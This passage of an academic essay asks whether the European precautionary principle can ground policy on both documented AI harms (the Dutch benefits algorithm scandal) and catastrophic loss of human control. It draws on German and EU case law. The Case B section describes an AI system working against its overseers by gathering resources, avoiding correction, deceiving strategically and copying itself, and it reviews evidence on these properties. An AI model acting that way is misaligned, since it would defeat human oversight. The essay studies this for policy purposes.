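# The European Precautionary Principle as Common Ground for AI Harms and Catastrophic Risk

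## The question and the terms it uses

The precautionary principle is a norm for public decisions that must be made before the science is settled. Under it, uncertainty about a serious threat does not by itself justify inaction. Sweden and West Germany wrote early versions into environmental law around 1970, and the member states of the European Union put the principle into the Maastricht Treaty in 1992. It has no settled wording, and scholars have counted at least 19 definitions, according to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*. Most versions include something worth protecting, a threat of serious damage, and a rule that missing proof does not excuse inaction. Stronger versions add a duty to act, or require whoever wants to introduce a product to show that it is safe. The EU's own version applies only where a preliminary scientific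 evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern.

Some AI systems have already hurt people. Others might one day cause damage on an unprecedented scale, for instance by escaping human control, or might never do so. European governments want advice on both problems, and their advisers would find it convenient to have one reason for acting on both. The precautionary principle is the obvious candidate because it is already part of European law and was intended for threats that are scientifically uncertain. It is less clear whether the principle can justify action on both problems.

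### Who gives the advice

A national ethics council is a standing group of scientists, doctors, lawyers, philosophers and theologians who advise a government and a parliament on the moral questions that new science raises. Its opinions are not binding. The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), which began work in 2008, has 26 members. The president of the Bundestag, the German parliament, appoints half of them on parliament's proposal and half on the government's. Members who disagree with an opinion can publish their dissent alongside it.

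A parliamentary technology assessment office does research for legislators on the likely consequences of a technology. Germany's is the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which a research institute in Karlsruhe has run since 1990. Its studies set out options and leave the choice to the members of parliament. In *KI-Systeme*, the introduction to a special issue of a German technology assessment journal, Humm, Lingner and colleagues (2021) gave technology assessment two tasks for AI. Assessors should first correct inflated public hopes and fears with facts, and then help steer the technology towards aims that society can defend. They saw the most room for steering during research, when the consequences are also hardest to foresee.

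An EU expert panel is a group of outside specialists whom the European Commission appoints to advise it on a specific subject. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, created one with up to 60 members, called the scientific panel of independent experts. It advises the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models. It can also send the office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. This gives it a much more direct role in enforcement than an ethics council or TAB has.

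### Case A: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A documented harm is an injury, a loss or a violation of rights that someone has traced to an AI system. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is among the best documented, but even this case is more complicated than most short accounts of it.

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and settles the final amount afterwards, so a family can end up owing money back. In 2013 the tax authority began to score applications with a "risk classification model", a self-learning algorithm meant to pick out claims likely to contain errors or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes what followed. A high score stopped the family's payments at once and sent the file to a civil servant, who could not see what had produced the score. The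 civil servant asked the parents for more evidence, often without telling them what was missing. A family could lose all the benefit it had received, easily tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature. If officials labelled parents as fraudsters, and the parents had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, they were automatically given a further label of deliberate intent or gross negligence and lost the right to repay in instalments. Families went into debt, lost their homes and broke up. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

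The model used dozens of indicators, including whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. In combination with other indicators, a foreign nationality raised the chance of selection for a check. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled this discriminatory in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision to fine the minister of finance €2.75 million. The fine covered three violations: the use of the nationality indicator from at least March 2016 to October 2018, the storage of data on dual nationality, and the use of nationality to search for organised fraud. The minister accepted the findings.

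The evidence of discrimination is solid, but the link between the model and the families' ruin is less direct. The algorithm picked people out, and the rest of the harm came from harsh rules, officials who would not explain themselves, and pressure to recover enough money to pay for the fraud detection. Amnesty International does not attribute all the harm to the model.

The number of victims is also in dispute. By the end of 2025, about 69,600 parents had applied and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, each due at least €30,000. These figures come from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), the progress report of the junior finance minister in charge of redress. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven insiders and internal documents, reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims. NL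 Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises the story in English. NRC's claim relies on records of letters that the tax authority sent before it stopped payments. In July the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), Sandra Palmen, told parliament that the report was incorrect and incomplete, because the records prove only that a standard letter was sent, not whether or how anyone replied. Palmen also declined to reassess the files, so the count will probably not change. The dispute is over how many parents the benefits system treated wrongly by any route, so neither figure is a count of people whom the algorithm harmed.

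In 2016 and 2017, four Dutch public bodies, including the Court of Audit and the National Ombudsman, warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. They were right, but the responsible politicians took years to acknowledge the scale of the problem. The warnings were about money rather than the algorithm, whose workings stayed hidden from the public for a long time.

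### Case B: loss of human control

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of mass death, societal collapse or permanent loss of human control. Existential risks are the subset that would end humanity or its prospects. Case B is loss of human control over a highly capable general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task.

Definitions of loss of control differ on whether it can be temporary. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety-engineering paper, quotes two definitions. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under that wording, a company that spends one afternoon unable to switch off its model has lost control of it. The International AI Safety Report requires that a system operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path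 to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts nearly the same words. Case B refers only to loss of control that cannot be reversed, because only that kind is catastrophic by definition.

People could lose control of AI systems in two ways. On the passive route, they hand decisions to AI systems because their competitors do, or because they have come to trust the systems, until the decisions are too complex for anyone to oversee. On the active route, a system works against the people overseeing it. The usual argument for expecting this is that an agent with almost any goal is more likely to achieve that goal if it gathers resources, keeps itself running and avoids correction.

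Case B has not happened, so the evidence for it is indirect. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that would make the active route possible, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy oneself. Three of them rated each study on whether it measured the property it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. They graded a study "speculative" if it failed on any of these points. They graded six of the eight properties "weakly plausible". They graded self-copying "speculative" because the two available studies had conflicting results, and situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, "weakly implausible". They graded loss of control overall "weakly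 plausible".

That grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence. Uuk and colleagues state that it is not a probability, so it should not be read as "unlikely". No study scored well on whether its results carry over to real use. Perhaps none ever will for the most dangerous properties, since a responsible laboratory would not release a model to test for them. The lead author works partly at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. Both facts would lead one to expect a higher grade than the reviewers gave. However, the studies cover models released up to mid-2025, and the models in use when the review appeared in October 2026 were considerably more capable.

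### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In everyday speech, people call both cases "risks", but decision theorists use the word more narrowly. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921, and later scholars of technology policy, such as Andy Stirling, added ignorance as a further category.

Under risk, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Suppose a tax office audits its scoring model and finds that it wrongly flags 30 families in every 1,000. With 10,000 applicant families, the office should expect to wrongly flag 300, and it can decide whether that is tolerable. More generally, a decision-maker can multiply the damage of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker can list the outcomes but has no sound basis for assigning probabilities, so they cannot calculate this sum. Under ignorance,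 the decision-maker does not know all the possible outcomes. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as a safe refrigerant around 1930, for example, did not foresee damage to the ozone layer.

Case A began as a fairly avoidable uncertainty. Anyone who looked at a fraud model with a nationality indicator could have identified the danger, but the tax authority did not know how often the model would go wrong because, as Amnesty International found, it did not assess the human rights risks before using the model. An office planning a similar system now can test it and count the errors, which moves the case most of the way from uncertainty to risk.

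Case B mostly involves uncertainty. Official documents can describe the outcome, but there is no series of past cases from which to calculate its probability. Experts offer percentages, but these are judgements rather than measured frequencies. Case B also involves some ignorance, because nobody can list everything that a system more capable than any yet tested might do.

According to the OECD, precaution is for threats on which the science is inconclusive. If officials can quantify the harm and have defined the level of protection they want, ordinary prevention is enough, and if the threat is imaginary, the principle does not apply. Case A may by now be too well understood to need precaution, and critics of Case B would say too little is known about it for the principle to apply. But the European Commission has conceded that the line between prevention and precaution is blurry in practice,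 so neither case can be ruled out yet.

### Two starting points

People who worry mostly about Case A tend to start from documented injuries to identifiable people. They blame institutions that used a tool carelessly against people with little power, and they ask for legal remedies. Amnesty International wants a ban on nationality data in this kind of risk scoring, binding human rights assessments, and a public register of government algorithms. To people with this view, talk of runaway machines can look like a distraction. Humm, Lingner and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no evidence that AI able to develop itself further was possible, and that it was in any case not within reach. They also wrote that every existing application was built for special tasks, which is no longer true of general-purpose models.

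People who worry mostly about Case B start from how large and irreversible the loss could be. They think waiting for documented victims defeats the purpose of precaution, and they ask for better tests of models and for independent evaluators. The disagreement is partly about how much evidence is enough. Uuk and colleagues tell regulators not to divert resources from better-evidenced risks, but they also argue that a single standard of evidence would be biased against dangers with complicated causes.

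The division also appears in official work. To complement other assessments, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered. Some of the risks it kept, such as AI-assisted fraud, already have documented victims. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" that is very close to the problem the precautionary principle is meant to handle: policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave society exposed.

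### The argument

The case for precaution as common ground comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. European advisory bodies accept precaution as a norm for AI.
2. Documented harms fall under it.
3. Catastrophic risks fall under it.
4. A norm that covers both tells these bodies what to do about both.

Therefore precaution gives them one rationale for acting on both.

The conclusion follows only if "precaution" has the same meaning throughout the argument. An ethics council might accept the mild version, under which uncertainty does not justify inaction, while the fourth premise relies on a stronger version that requires particular measures. The comparison of the principle's versions addresses this problem. The same rationale could also support different policies, such as a ban in one case and a research programme in the other.

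The first premise is a factual claim that can be checked against the public statements of European bodies on AI and precaution. The discussion of documented harms addresses the second, including the suspicion that prevention already covers those harms. The third depends on whether the risk in Case B is more than purely hypothetical, as the EU courts require. The fourth needs an answer to two objections, that precaution cannot rank one risk against another and that in practice it turns into opposition to technology.

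## Vorsorge in German law and philosophy

Most histories of the European precautionary principle begin with *Vorsorge*, the German word for precaution. The OECD cites a West German Clean Air Act of 1970 that was meant to stop harmful effects from developing. The 1970 text was probably a draft, because the federal parliament gained a general power to legislate on air pollution only in 1972. The statute that lasted is the Federal Immission Control Act (Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz) of 1974. Immission means pollution at the place it reaches, as distinct from emission at the source.

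The Act gave operators of large industrial plants two duties. They had to build and run the plant so that it could not cause harmful environmental effects or other dangers. They also had to take Vorsorge against harmful effects, above all by limiting emissions as far as the state of the art allowed. Suppose a smelter gives off sulphur dioxide, but the concentration in the next village stays below the level at which doctors expect anyone to fall ill. The operator has met the first duty. Under the second, the operator must still install the filter that comparable modern plants use, even without proof that this smelter's emissions hurt anyone.

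This mattered in practice for tall chimneys, which spread sulphur over hundreds of kilometres, so nobody could trace a dying tree to a particular chimney. In 1983 the federal government ordered large power stations to sharply cut their sulphur emissions, while scientists were still arguing about what was killing the German forests.

### A wider word than "precaution"

In everyday German, *Vorsorge* mostly means taking care of things in good time. *Altersvorsorge* is saving for old age, and a *Vorsorgeuntersuchung* is a medical check-up for someone who feels well. In nuclear law, *Deckungsvorsorge* is the financial cover for damage from an accident, which a bill published by the Bundestag in the mid-1980s would have raised to 10 billion marks. These uses have little to do with scientific uncertainty.

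Environmental policy kept much of this breadth. In 1976 the federal government wrote that environmental policy should go beyond averting dangers and repairing damage, and should use natural resources sparingly. Some lawyers read the Vorsorge duty in the 1974 Act as a planning rule that today's factories should not use up all the pollution the air can take, so that later factories and residents have room. Looking ahead also required experts, and on 28 December 1971 the government set up a standing council to assess the state of the environment and where it was heading (Rat von Sachverständigen für Umweltfragen, *Aspekte einer längerfristigen Umweltpolitik*, 1978). In 1994 parliament added an article to the constitution obliging the state to protect the natural foundations of life on behalf of future generations.

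Article 191 of the EU treaty lists precaution and preventive action as separate principles, but Vorsorge covers much of both. A German body that recommends Vorsorge for AI may therefore want only monitoring and planning, and its recommendation does not necessarily imply a finding about scientific uncertainty.

### Danger, risk and residual risk

German technology law sorts possible harm into three zones, and the state's duty is different in each.

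The oldest of the three concepts is danger (*Gefahr*), which comes from police law. Marburger (1981), in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, gives the definition that Prussian judges developed in their rulings. A danger is a situation that, if events take their course, will with sufficient probability damage something the law protects. The authorities must avert a danger even if they are not certain that the damage will occur. A police officer can usually judge the probability from everyday experience, but for a boiler or a reactor the authorities need experts.

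The greater the possible damage, the lower the probability that counts as "sufficient". Engineers multiply probability by damage to calculate risk, and the law follows the same idea without the calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that officials treated an expected loss of one life per hundred years as the point where danger begins. A machine that would kill one person if it failed would reach that point at a yearly failure probability of 1 in 100, and a plant that would kill 10,000 people would reach it at 1 in a million. German law sets no such figure, but Marburger writes that even a remote possibility can in exceptional cases amount to a danger.

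Risk, in the narrower legal sense, is possible harm that is too unlikely or too poorly understood to count as a danger. The state must reduce such risk as far as is proportionate, a duty called Vorsorge. Many lawyers held that cost matters only for risks and that the authorities must avert a danger whatever the cost. Marburger agreed for clear cases, but pointed out that danger and risk differ only in degree, so fewer cases are clear than the rule implies. He also wanted regulators to count the risk of doing without a technology, such as an inadequate energy supply.

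Without a limit on the sliding scale, the required probability would fall towards zero as the imagined damage grew, and any story about the end of the world, however implausible, would count as a danger. German law therefore sets a threshold below which a risk is residual risk (*Restrisiko*), which everyone must bear and nobody can demand protection against.

### Kalkar: the limit of practical reason

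The leading case on that floor is the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder, a reactor that produces plutonium as it runs, at Kalkar on the lower Rhine. A farmer who owned land within a mile of the site sued and lost in the first court, but the appeal court had doubts about the statute itself. Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act allowed officials to license a reactor only if the applicant took every necessary precaution against damage in the light of existing science and technology. According to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), the appeal court thought the section violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law in so far as it let officials license fast breeders. In its view, something as momentous as a plutonium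 economy needed clearer instructions from parliament, so it referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

The Constitutional Court upheld the section. Parliament had made the basic decision to use nuclear energy and did not have to specify how much risk it accepted. The judges even preferred the vague wording, because a fixed safety standard goes out of date, whereas a reference to current science obliges operators to do more as knowledge improves. They called this "dynamic protection of fundamental rights".

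The judges held that officials could grant a licence even though nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. An accident had to be as unlikely as possible, and the worse its consequences would be, the less likely it had to be. The judges did not require absolute safety because they thought that empirical knowledge is always approximate and open to correction by new experience, so such a requirement would rule out almost every licence for any technology. Estimates based on "practical reason" had to be enough, and citizens had to share the remaining uncertainty.

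The court set no numerical threshold for practical reason. Roughly, a harm belongs to residual risk if it is practically excluded according to the best current science and engineering, and if the remaining doubt comes from the limits of human knowledge. An authority cannot classify a hazard as residual risk merely because it has not investigated it. The judges said that every organ of the state must make every effort to recognise possible dangers in time, and that parliament may have to reopen its decision if circumstances change. The reactor at Kalkar was finished in 1985 but never went into operation.

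### Wyhl: causal links that nobody can confirm or deny

Kalkar left a gap in the middle of the scheme, where experts cannot say whether a harmful mechanism exists and so cannot estimate how likely it is to cause damage. The Federal Administrative Court addressed this problem on 19 December 1985, in a case about the first partial licence for a nuclear power station at Wyhl, a village on the upper Rhine. Opponents had occupied the building site in 1975. A court in Freiburg annulled the licence in 1977 because the plans had no protection against a bursting reactor vessel, and an appeal court reversed that ruling in 1982. The Federal Administrative Court had to decide what "necessary precaution" covered and how closely judges could review it.

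In Wyhl, the court held that Vorsorge extends to harm that officials cannot exclude because, on present knowledge, experts can neither affirm nor deny certain causal links. The court called such a case a suspicion of danger, or a potential for concern, which is not yet a danger. The licensing authority must take theoretical considerations and calculations into account as well as what engineers have learned from experience. For example, researchers could neither prove nor rule out that a very low dose of radiation causes cancer. Officials could have ignored that possibility if the law had covered only danger, but after Wyhl they had to deal with it before they issued a licence.

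But the court also left the assessment to the government. Judges may check whether officials gathered the evidence and evaluated it with enough caution, but may not substitute their own view of a scientific dispute. More than twenty years later, another court still cited Wyhl on the limits of judicial review. Its letter is quoted in a pleading against the Biblis reactor, published by the physicians' organisation IPPNW. The plaintiffs in Wyhl obtained a broad definition of Vorsorge but lost their case, although the power station was never built. *Licensing procedure by steps, indemnity precaution, control by administrative courts* (1986) already treated the ruling's concepts as important for other fields of law.

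### The boundary moves

Officials decide case by case whether a risk calls for precaution or counts as residual risk, so the same event can be classified either way. The Federal Administrative Court of Germany's *Judgment of 21 January 2021* (2021) concerns terrorists flying an aircraft into a nuclear site. In 2012 the court had ruled that this scenario calls for precaution. In 2021 an environmental association relied on that ruling to challenge the dismantling of Isar 1, a closed reactor in Bavaria. The court accepted that a crash onto the new areas for low-level and medium-level waste was residual risk, because it could do little damage and the areas would make a poor symbolic target.

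The line can also move over time. After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to speed up the end of nuclear power in Germany. It relied on an ethics commission's finding that the risks of German reactors had not changed but that people now saw them as real. Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk*, considers this constitutional because parliament may re-evaluate a known risk in the light of experience. He is more critical of the politics, because parliament had decided that the risk was too great for the country and then accepted it for another decade. (The last reactors closed in April 2023.) Residual risk is thus partly a political category, because it depends on what a majority will accept.

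### Jonas and the heuristics of fear

The philosopher Hans Jonas published *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* in 1979 and the English version, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, in 1984. The book appeared five years after the Immission Control Act and a year after the Kalkar ruling, so it was not the origin of the precautionary principle, though people sometimes name it as such. Jonas gave Vorsorge a philosophical justification and proposed a rule stricter than any the German courts have adopted.

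Jonas argues that older ethics dealt mostly with people who were close by and effects that came soon, such as a broken promise to a neighbour. Modern technology has effects that accumulate, reach around the world and may be irreversible, and our ability to predict them lags behind our power to cause them. Jonas adds the moral premise that humanity has an unconditional duty to go on existing, and to do so in a condition worth calling human. His model is a parent's responsibility for an infant, which does not depend on getting anything back. He holds that we owe people who are not yet born a world they can live in, even though they cannot bargain with us or complain.

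Jonas's "heuristics of fear" is a method for finding out what is at stake. We notice an evil more readily than a good. Most people, for example, think about their health mainly when they are ill. So Jonas wants decision-makers to picture the distant harm and let it frighten them, because they will learn from the fear what they value.

Jonas argues that when the stakes are ultimate, a bad prognosis should count for more than a good one. A huge undertaking has many more ways to fail than to succeed. Evolution's mistakes were tolerable because it took small steps, but technology takes large ones. Technical developments also gather momentum, so the best time to stop them is at the beginning. And nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence for the sake of an improvement it can live without. For ultimate stakes, Jonas would even treat a doubtful but possible catastrophe as if it were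 certain. This comes close to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

The main criticism of Jonas's rule is that giving up a technology can also have a bad prognosis. Marburger, writing two years after Jonas, predicted that a return to pre-industrial production would bring unimaginable catastrophes. If both options could end in catastrophe, the rule cannot choose between them. The philosopher Karl-Otto Apel similarly objected that preserving humanity may itself require technical and social progress. This criticism is right about wholesale renunciation, but a country can give up one type of reactor without returning to pre-industrial production, and where only one option puts humanity at stake, Jonas's rule gives a clear answer. The bigger weakness is that Jonas asks for so little evidence that someone could use the rule to stop almost any experiment by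 imagining a physically implausible catastrophe. Writers on AI still take up his work. *Prinzip Mensch* (Nemitz and Pfeffer, 2020) devotes several sections to Jonas, including one on the heuristics of fear.

### The end of the world before a German court

A German woman living in Zurich, some 220 km from the particle physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, tried to stop an experiment in much this way. She feared that CERN's new accelerator would create small black holes that would swallow the Earth, perhaps in less than five years. She asked the German courts to make the government, as a member of CERN, press for lower energies until someone had refuted the warning empirically. In February 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court refused to take up her complaint (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). It found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", as translated in the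 news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010).

The judges nevertheless repeated that the required probability falls as the possible harm grows, and said that a scientific project must not go ahead unless an apocalyptic outcome is practically excluded. If there is a comprehensible account of how a catastrophe could happen, and scientists either discuss the possibility or cannot fully exclude it, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state itself takes part in the risky activity, it must stop. Hypothetical chains of events that do not raise reasonable doubt of this kind count as residual risk.

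The black hole scenario failed this test. Most physicists ruled out its premises on good evidence. Cosmic rays have always produced similar collisions in the atmosphere, and neutron stars could not exist if small black holes destroyed celestial bodies. The few dissenters claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that this was not enough, because otherwise the authorities could never tell a relevant warning from a mere prophecy. The order is a weaker precedent than Kalkar because it came from a three-judge chamber that found the complaint inadmissible, so the judges did not need to say when a possible catastrophe calls for action in order to decide the case.

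### Where Cases A and B belong

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal falls in the zone of danger. An office that wanted to run the same model under the same rules today would know from experience that families would probably suffer discrimination and lose money they were entitled to. It would have to prevent this, whatever it might save by catching fraud. In 2013 the danger was less clear, because nobody had measured how the model behaved. In the terms of the Wyhl judgment, there was a suspicion of danger, which should have led to an investigation before the model went into use.

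Case A fits the German scheme a little awkwardly. Marburger confined technical risk to physical dangers from machines and substances, and explicitly excluded threats to privacy from data processing. But the police-law concept of danger is broader and also covers threats to individual rights. The scheme also mostly assumes that the state is protecting people from someone else, whereas in the Netherlands the tax authority did the damage itself. That makes the duty simpler, since a state that is violating people's rights has to stop. The reason for acting on Case A is still that the harm is known, and Vorsorge adds little to that reason.

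Irreversible loss of control over AI is much harder to classify. A German lawyer would hesitate to call it a danger, because nobody has a sound basis for saying it is sufficiently probable. Its classification therefore depends on where residual risk begins.

A sceptic could compare Case B to the black holes in the CERN case, because it also predicts a global catastrophe that no one has observed, and its supporters sometimes argue for it on the grounds that no one has refuted it. I would not take the comparison far, and the CERN order does not support doing so.

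Physicists could check the black hole scenario against a natural experiment that had been running for billions of years, and most considered its premises refuted. There is no similar reassurance about AI systems more capable than any yet tested. Readers can also follow how such systems might lead to disaster, and scientists discuss this in official reports. The evidence that Uuk and colleagues reviewed is weak, but it is better than any evidence for the black hole scenario.

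The weak point is the step from test results, which may not carry over to real use, to an irreversible loss of control. Experts can therefore neither affirm nor deny the decisive causal link, which is almost word for word the situation in which the Wyhl judgment requires Vorsorge. On this reading, Case B poses more than residual risk, though the argument applies rules for reactors and particle physics to software, and a German court might not accept the analogy. Even a court that did would leave the choice of measures largely to the government. It would check whether ministers had examined the evidence seriously, but would be very unlikely to order them to halt a model.

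## The legal test in the European Union

The treaty text behind the EU's precautionary principle is very short. Since 1986 the European Community had based its environmental policy on preventing damage, dealing with it at its source and making polluters pay. The member states added the precautionary principle in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 without defining it. The principle is now in Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A few months after Maastricht, governments agreed on a fuller wording in the Rio Declaration, but the EU treaty does not include that wording. Article 191(3) requires environmental policy to take account of the available scientific data and of the costs and benefits of acting or not acting.

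The EU's judges had to apply the precautionary principle before anyone had explained it. In 1996 the European Commission, the EU's executive, banned exports of British beef because of BSE ("mad cow disease"), which scientists had just linked to a fatal brain disease in people. The United Kingdom sued, and in May 1998 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the ban. It held that EU institutions may protect human health before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. The court supported this with the treaty's article on the environment, so precaution reached food safety without any change to the treaty.

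Trading partners had reason to be suspicious of the precautionary principle, because a government that can restrict imports without proof of harm can easily protect its own farmers. The United States and Canada had already taken the EU to the World Trade Organization over its ban on hormone-treated beef. In April 1999 the member states' ministers asked the Commission for clear guidelines on applying the principle.

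### The Communication of February 2000

The European Commission published the guidelines ten months later in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). As guidance, the document does not change the treaty or any statute. One of its stated aims was to prevent governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism.

According to the EU's official summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an authority may invoke the principle only if three conditions hold. First, someone must have identified a potentially adverse effect, for example that a new food preservative damages the livers of rats at high doses. Second, scientists must evaluate the available data as completely as they can. They describe the hazard, work out how the damage depends on the dose, estimate how much of the preservative people eat, and combine these findings into an estimate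 of the risk. The third condition concerns the extent of the uncertainty. The authority may invoke the principle if the scientists report that they cannot tell whether thirty years of normal use would harm anyone, but it does not need the principle if they report that one consumer in 10,000 will fall ill, because it can act on that figure.

The Commission said that authorities should take account of a warning even if only a minority of scientists support it, provided that the minority is credible and reputable. It also said that they should not use the lack of a proven causal link or a calculated probability to justify inaction.

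The Commission placed the principle in risk management, the stage at which officials and politicians decide what to do about a risk. Scientists assess the risk beforehand and apply their own kind of caution. For example, a toxicologist setting an acceptable daily intake applies a safety factor because people differ from the rats used in tests and from one another. The Commission warned against confusing this caution with the precautionary principle. It also acknowledged that scientists who combine worst-case assumptions will exaggerate the real risk, although they can be fairly sure they have not underestimated it.

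Even if all three conditions hold, the authority does not have to act. The European Commission called the choice political, because it depends on how much risk a society will accept, and wrote that a decision to do nothing "may be a response in its own right". An authority that does act can choose anything from a ban to a research programme or a public warning. Two governments could therefore invoke the principle against the same product, with one banning it and the other funding a study.

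Any measure must then meet five standards. The Commission did not invent them for precaution, and they apply to all risk management.

The measure must be proportional to the level of protection the authority has chosen. For the preservative, a lower permitted dose might be enough. A total ban can be excessive, though it is sometimes the only possible response. The Commission added that authorities should count harm that will appear only in ten or twenty years or fall on later generations, because they can reduce such harm only at the time of exposure. But measures "must not aim at zero risk", which the Commission thought rarely exists.

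Non-discrimination requires the authority to treat comparable cases alike, so it cannot ban the imported preservative and permit an identical domestic one. Consistency requires it to compare the new preservative with better-understood products. If it tolerates a well-studied preservative with a similar risk to the liver, it should not restrict the new one much more severely. Consistency is difficult to apply to a technology that has no well-studied equivalent.

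The authority must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, including the food poisoning that the preservative would have prevented. This should include an economic analysis where possible, but it also covers public acceptability and other factors that have no price, and health outweighs economic considerations. Finally, the authority must review the measure as the science develops. The measure is provisional but has no fixed expiry date. It can stay in place as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk seems too high, and research should continue in the meantime.

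EU law requires companies to prove their products safe only in some cases. Drugs, pesticides and food additives need approval before they can be sold, so the law treats them as dangerous until the manufacturer has shown otherwise. For most other products, consumers or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. A precautionary measure can shift that burden of proof to the producer, but the Commission wanted authorities to decide this case by case and refused to make it a general rule.

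### Pfizer: proof and conjecture

The Communication did not specify how much evidence is enough. The leading case on this question is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99), which the Court of First Instance, the lower EU court, decided on 11 September 2002.

Farmers at the time mixed small doses of antibiotics into animal feed to make the animals gain weight faster. One of these antibiotics was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. It belongs to the streptogramins, a class of drugs that doctors also use to treat infections in people. Many scientists had warned since the 1970s that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to such drugs and that the resistance would spread to people, for instance through food. The drugs would then no longer work for patients.

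Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes the mixed evidence. Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in January 1998, based on a report by the Danish Veterinary Laboratory. The laboratory conceded that there was no acute threat to public health, because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins. The Commission consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, which concluded in July that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. The committee held that nobody could complete a risk assessment without measuring how much resistance came from livestock. A week later Denmark submitted an experiment on live rats, which provided further evidence that resistance could pass from animals to people. The committee replied that the experiment added nothing new.

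On 17 December 1998, the Council, where the member states' ministers meet, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed anyway. It described the ban as an interim measure and left four other growth promoters on the market.

Pfizer argued that the Council had acted for political reasons and was pursuing zero risk. It said the institutions had to show that the harm was probable, even if it had not happened yet. Pfizer added that no company can prove a substance will never hurt anyone, so a zero-risk test would soon paralyse innovation.

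The judges accepted part of this. They agreed that zero risk is an impossible standard and ruled that a preventive measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical" view of the risk, meaning conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. But they held that the institutions do not need conclusive evidence that the risk is real or of how serious the harm would be. A measure is lawful if the scientific data available when the authority adopts it adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they do not fully demonstrate it. The authority must show that it obtained as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, and that this assessment gave it an objective basis for concluding that there was a risk.

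The court defined risk as a function of the probability that a product will damage something the law protects. The authority has to decide what combination of probability and severity is unacceptable, and it may consider whether the damage would be lasting, irreversible or delayed. In *Pfizer*, however, nobody could calculate the probability, so the Council had to judge on incomplete data whether the risk had become too high.

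The court upheld the ban under that standard. Pfizer argued that Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully, that resistant bacteria endangered only patients with weak immune systems, and that new antibiotics were on the way. The judges answered that researchers had observed resistance around the world and that it was virtually irreversible. They also thought it legitimate to keep as many antibiotics as possible effective, especially for the weakest patients.

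The adverse opinion from the EU's own scientific committee was a harder problem for the Council. The judges held that such a committee only advises, because its members have scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate. They also held that an authority that departs from expert advice must give reasons of at least equal scientific quality. The Council had mostly relied on the facts in the committee's opinion but drawn a different conclusion. It could also cite the World Health Organization and other bodies, which in 1997 and 1998 had recommended ending the practice immediately or gradually, according to a court press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

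On the same day, in *Alpharma*, the court upheld the ban on bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics. The scientific committee had given no opinion on that product, but the court let the institutions rely on what they knew about similar antibiotics. Evidence about a class of products can therefore justify action against one product in that class.

EU judges check only for a manifest error, a misuse of power or a clear excess of discretion, so in *Pfizer*, as in the German *Wyhl* case, they did not decide which scientists were right. The court also gave the Communication more authority than guidance normally has. The Communication could not bind the Council, because the Commission had published it more than a year after the ban, but the court treated its account of risk assessment as a statement of existing law.

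Under the ruling, the scientific assessment has to come from experts whose work is excellent, independent and transparent. A national ethics council would not normally meet this requirement for a technical question about AI, however good its opinion was. It is better suited to advising on the political question of how much risk people should have to accept. An authority that relied only on an ethics council's opinion would probably lose in court.

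### What later cases changed

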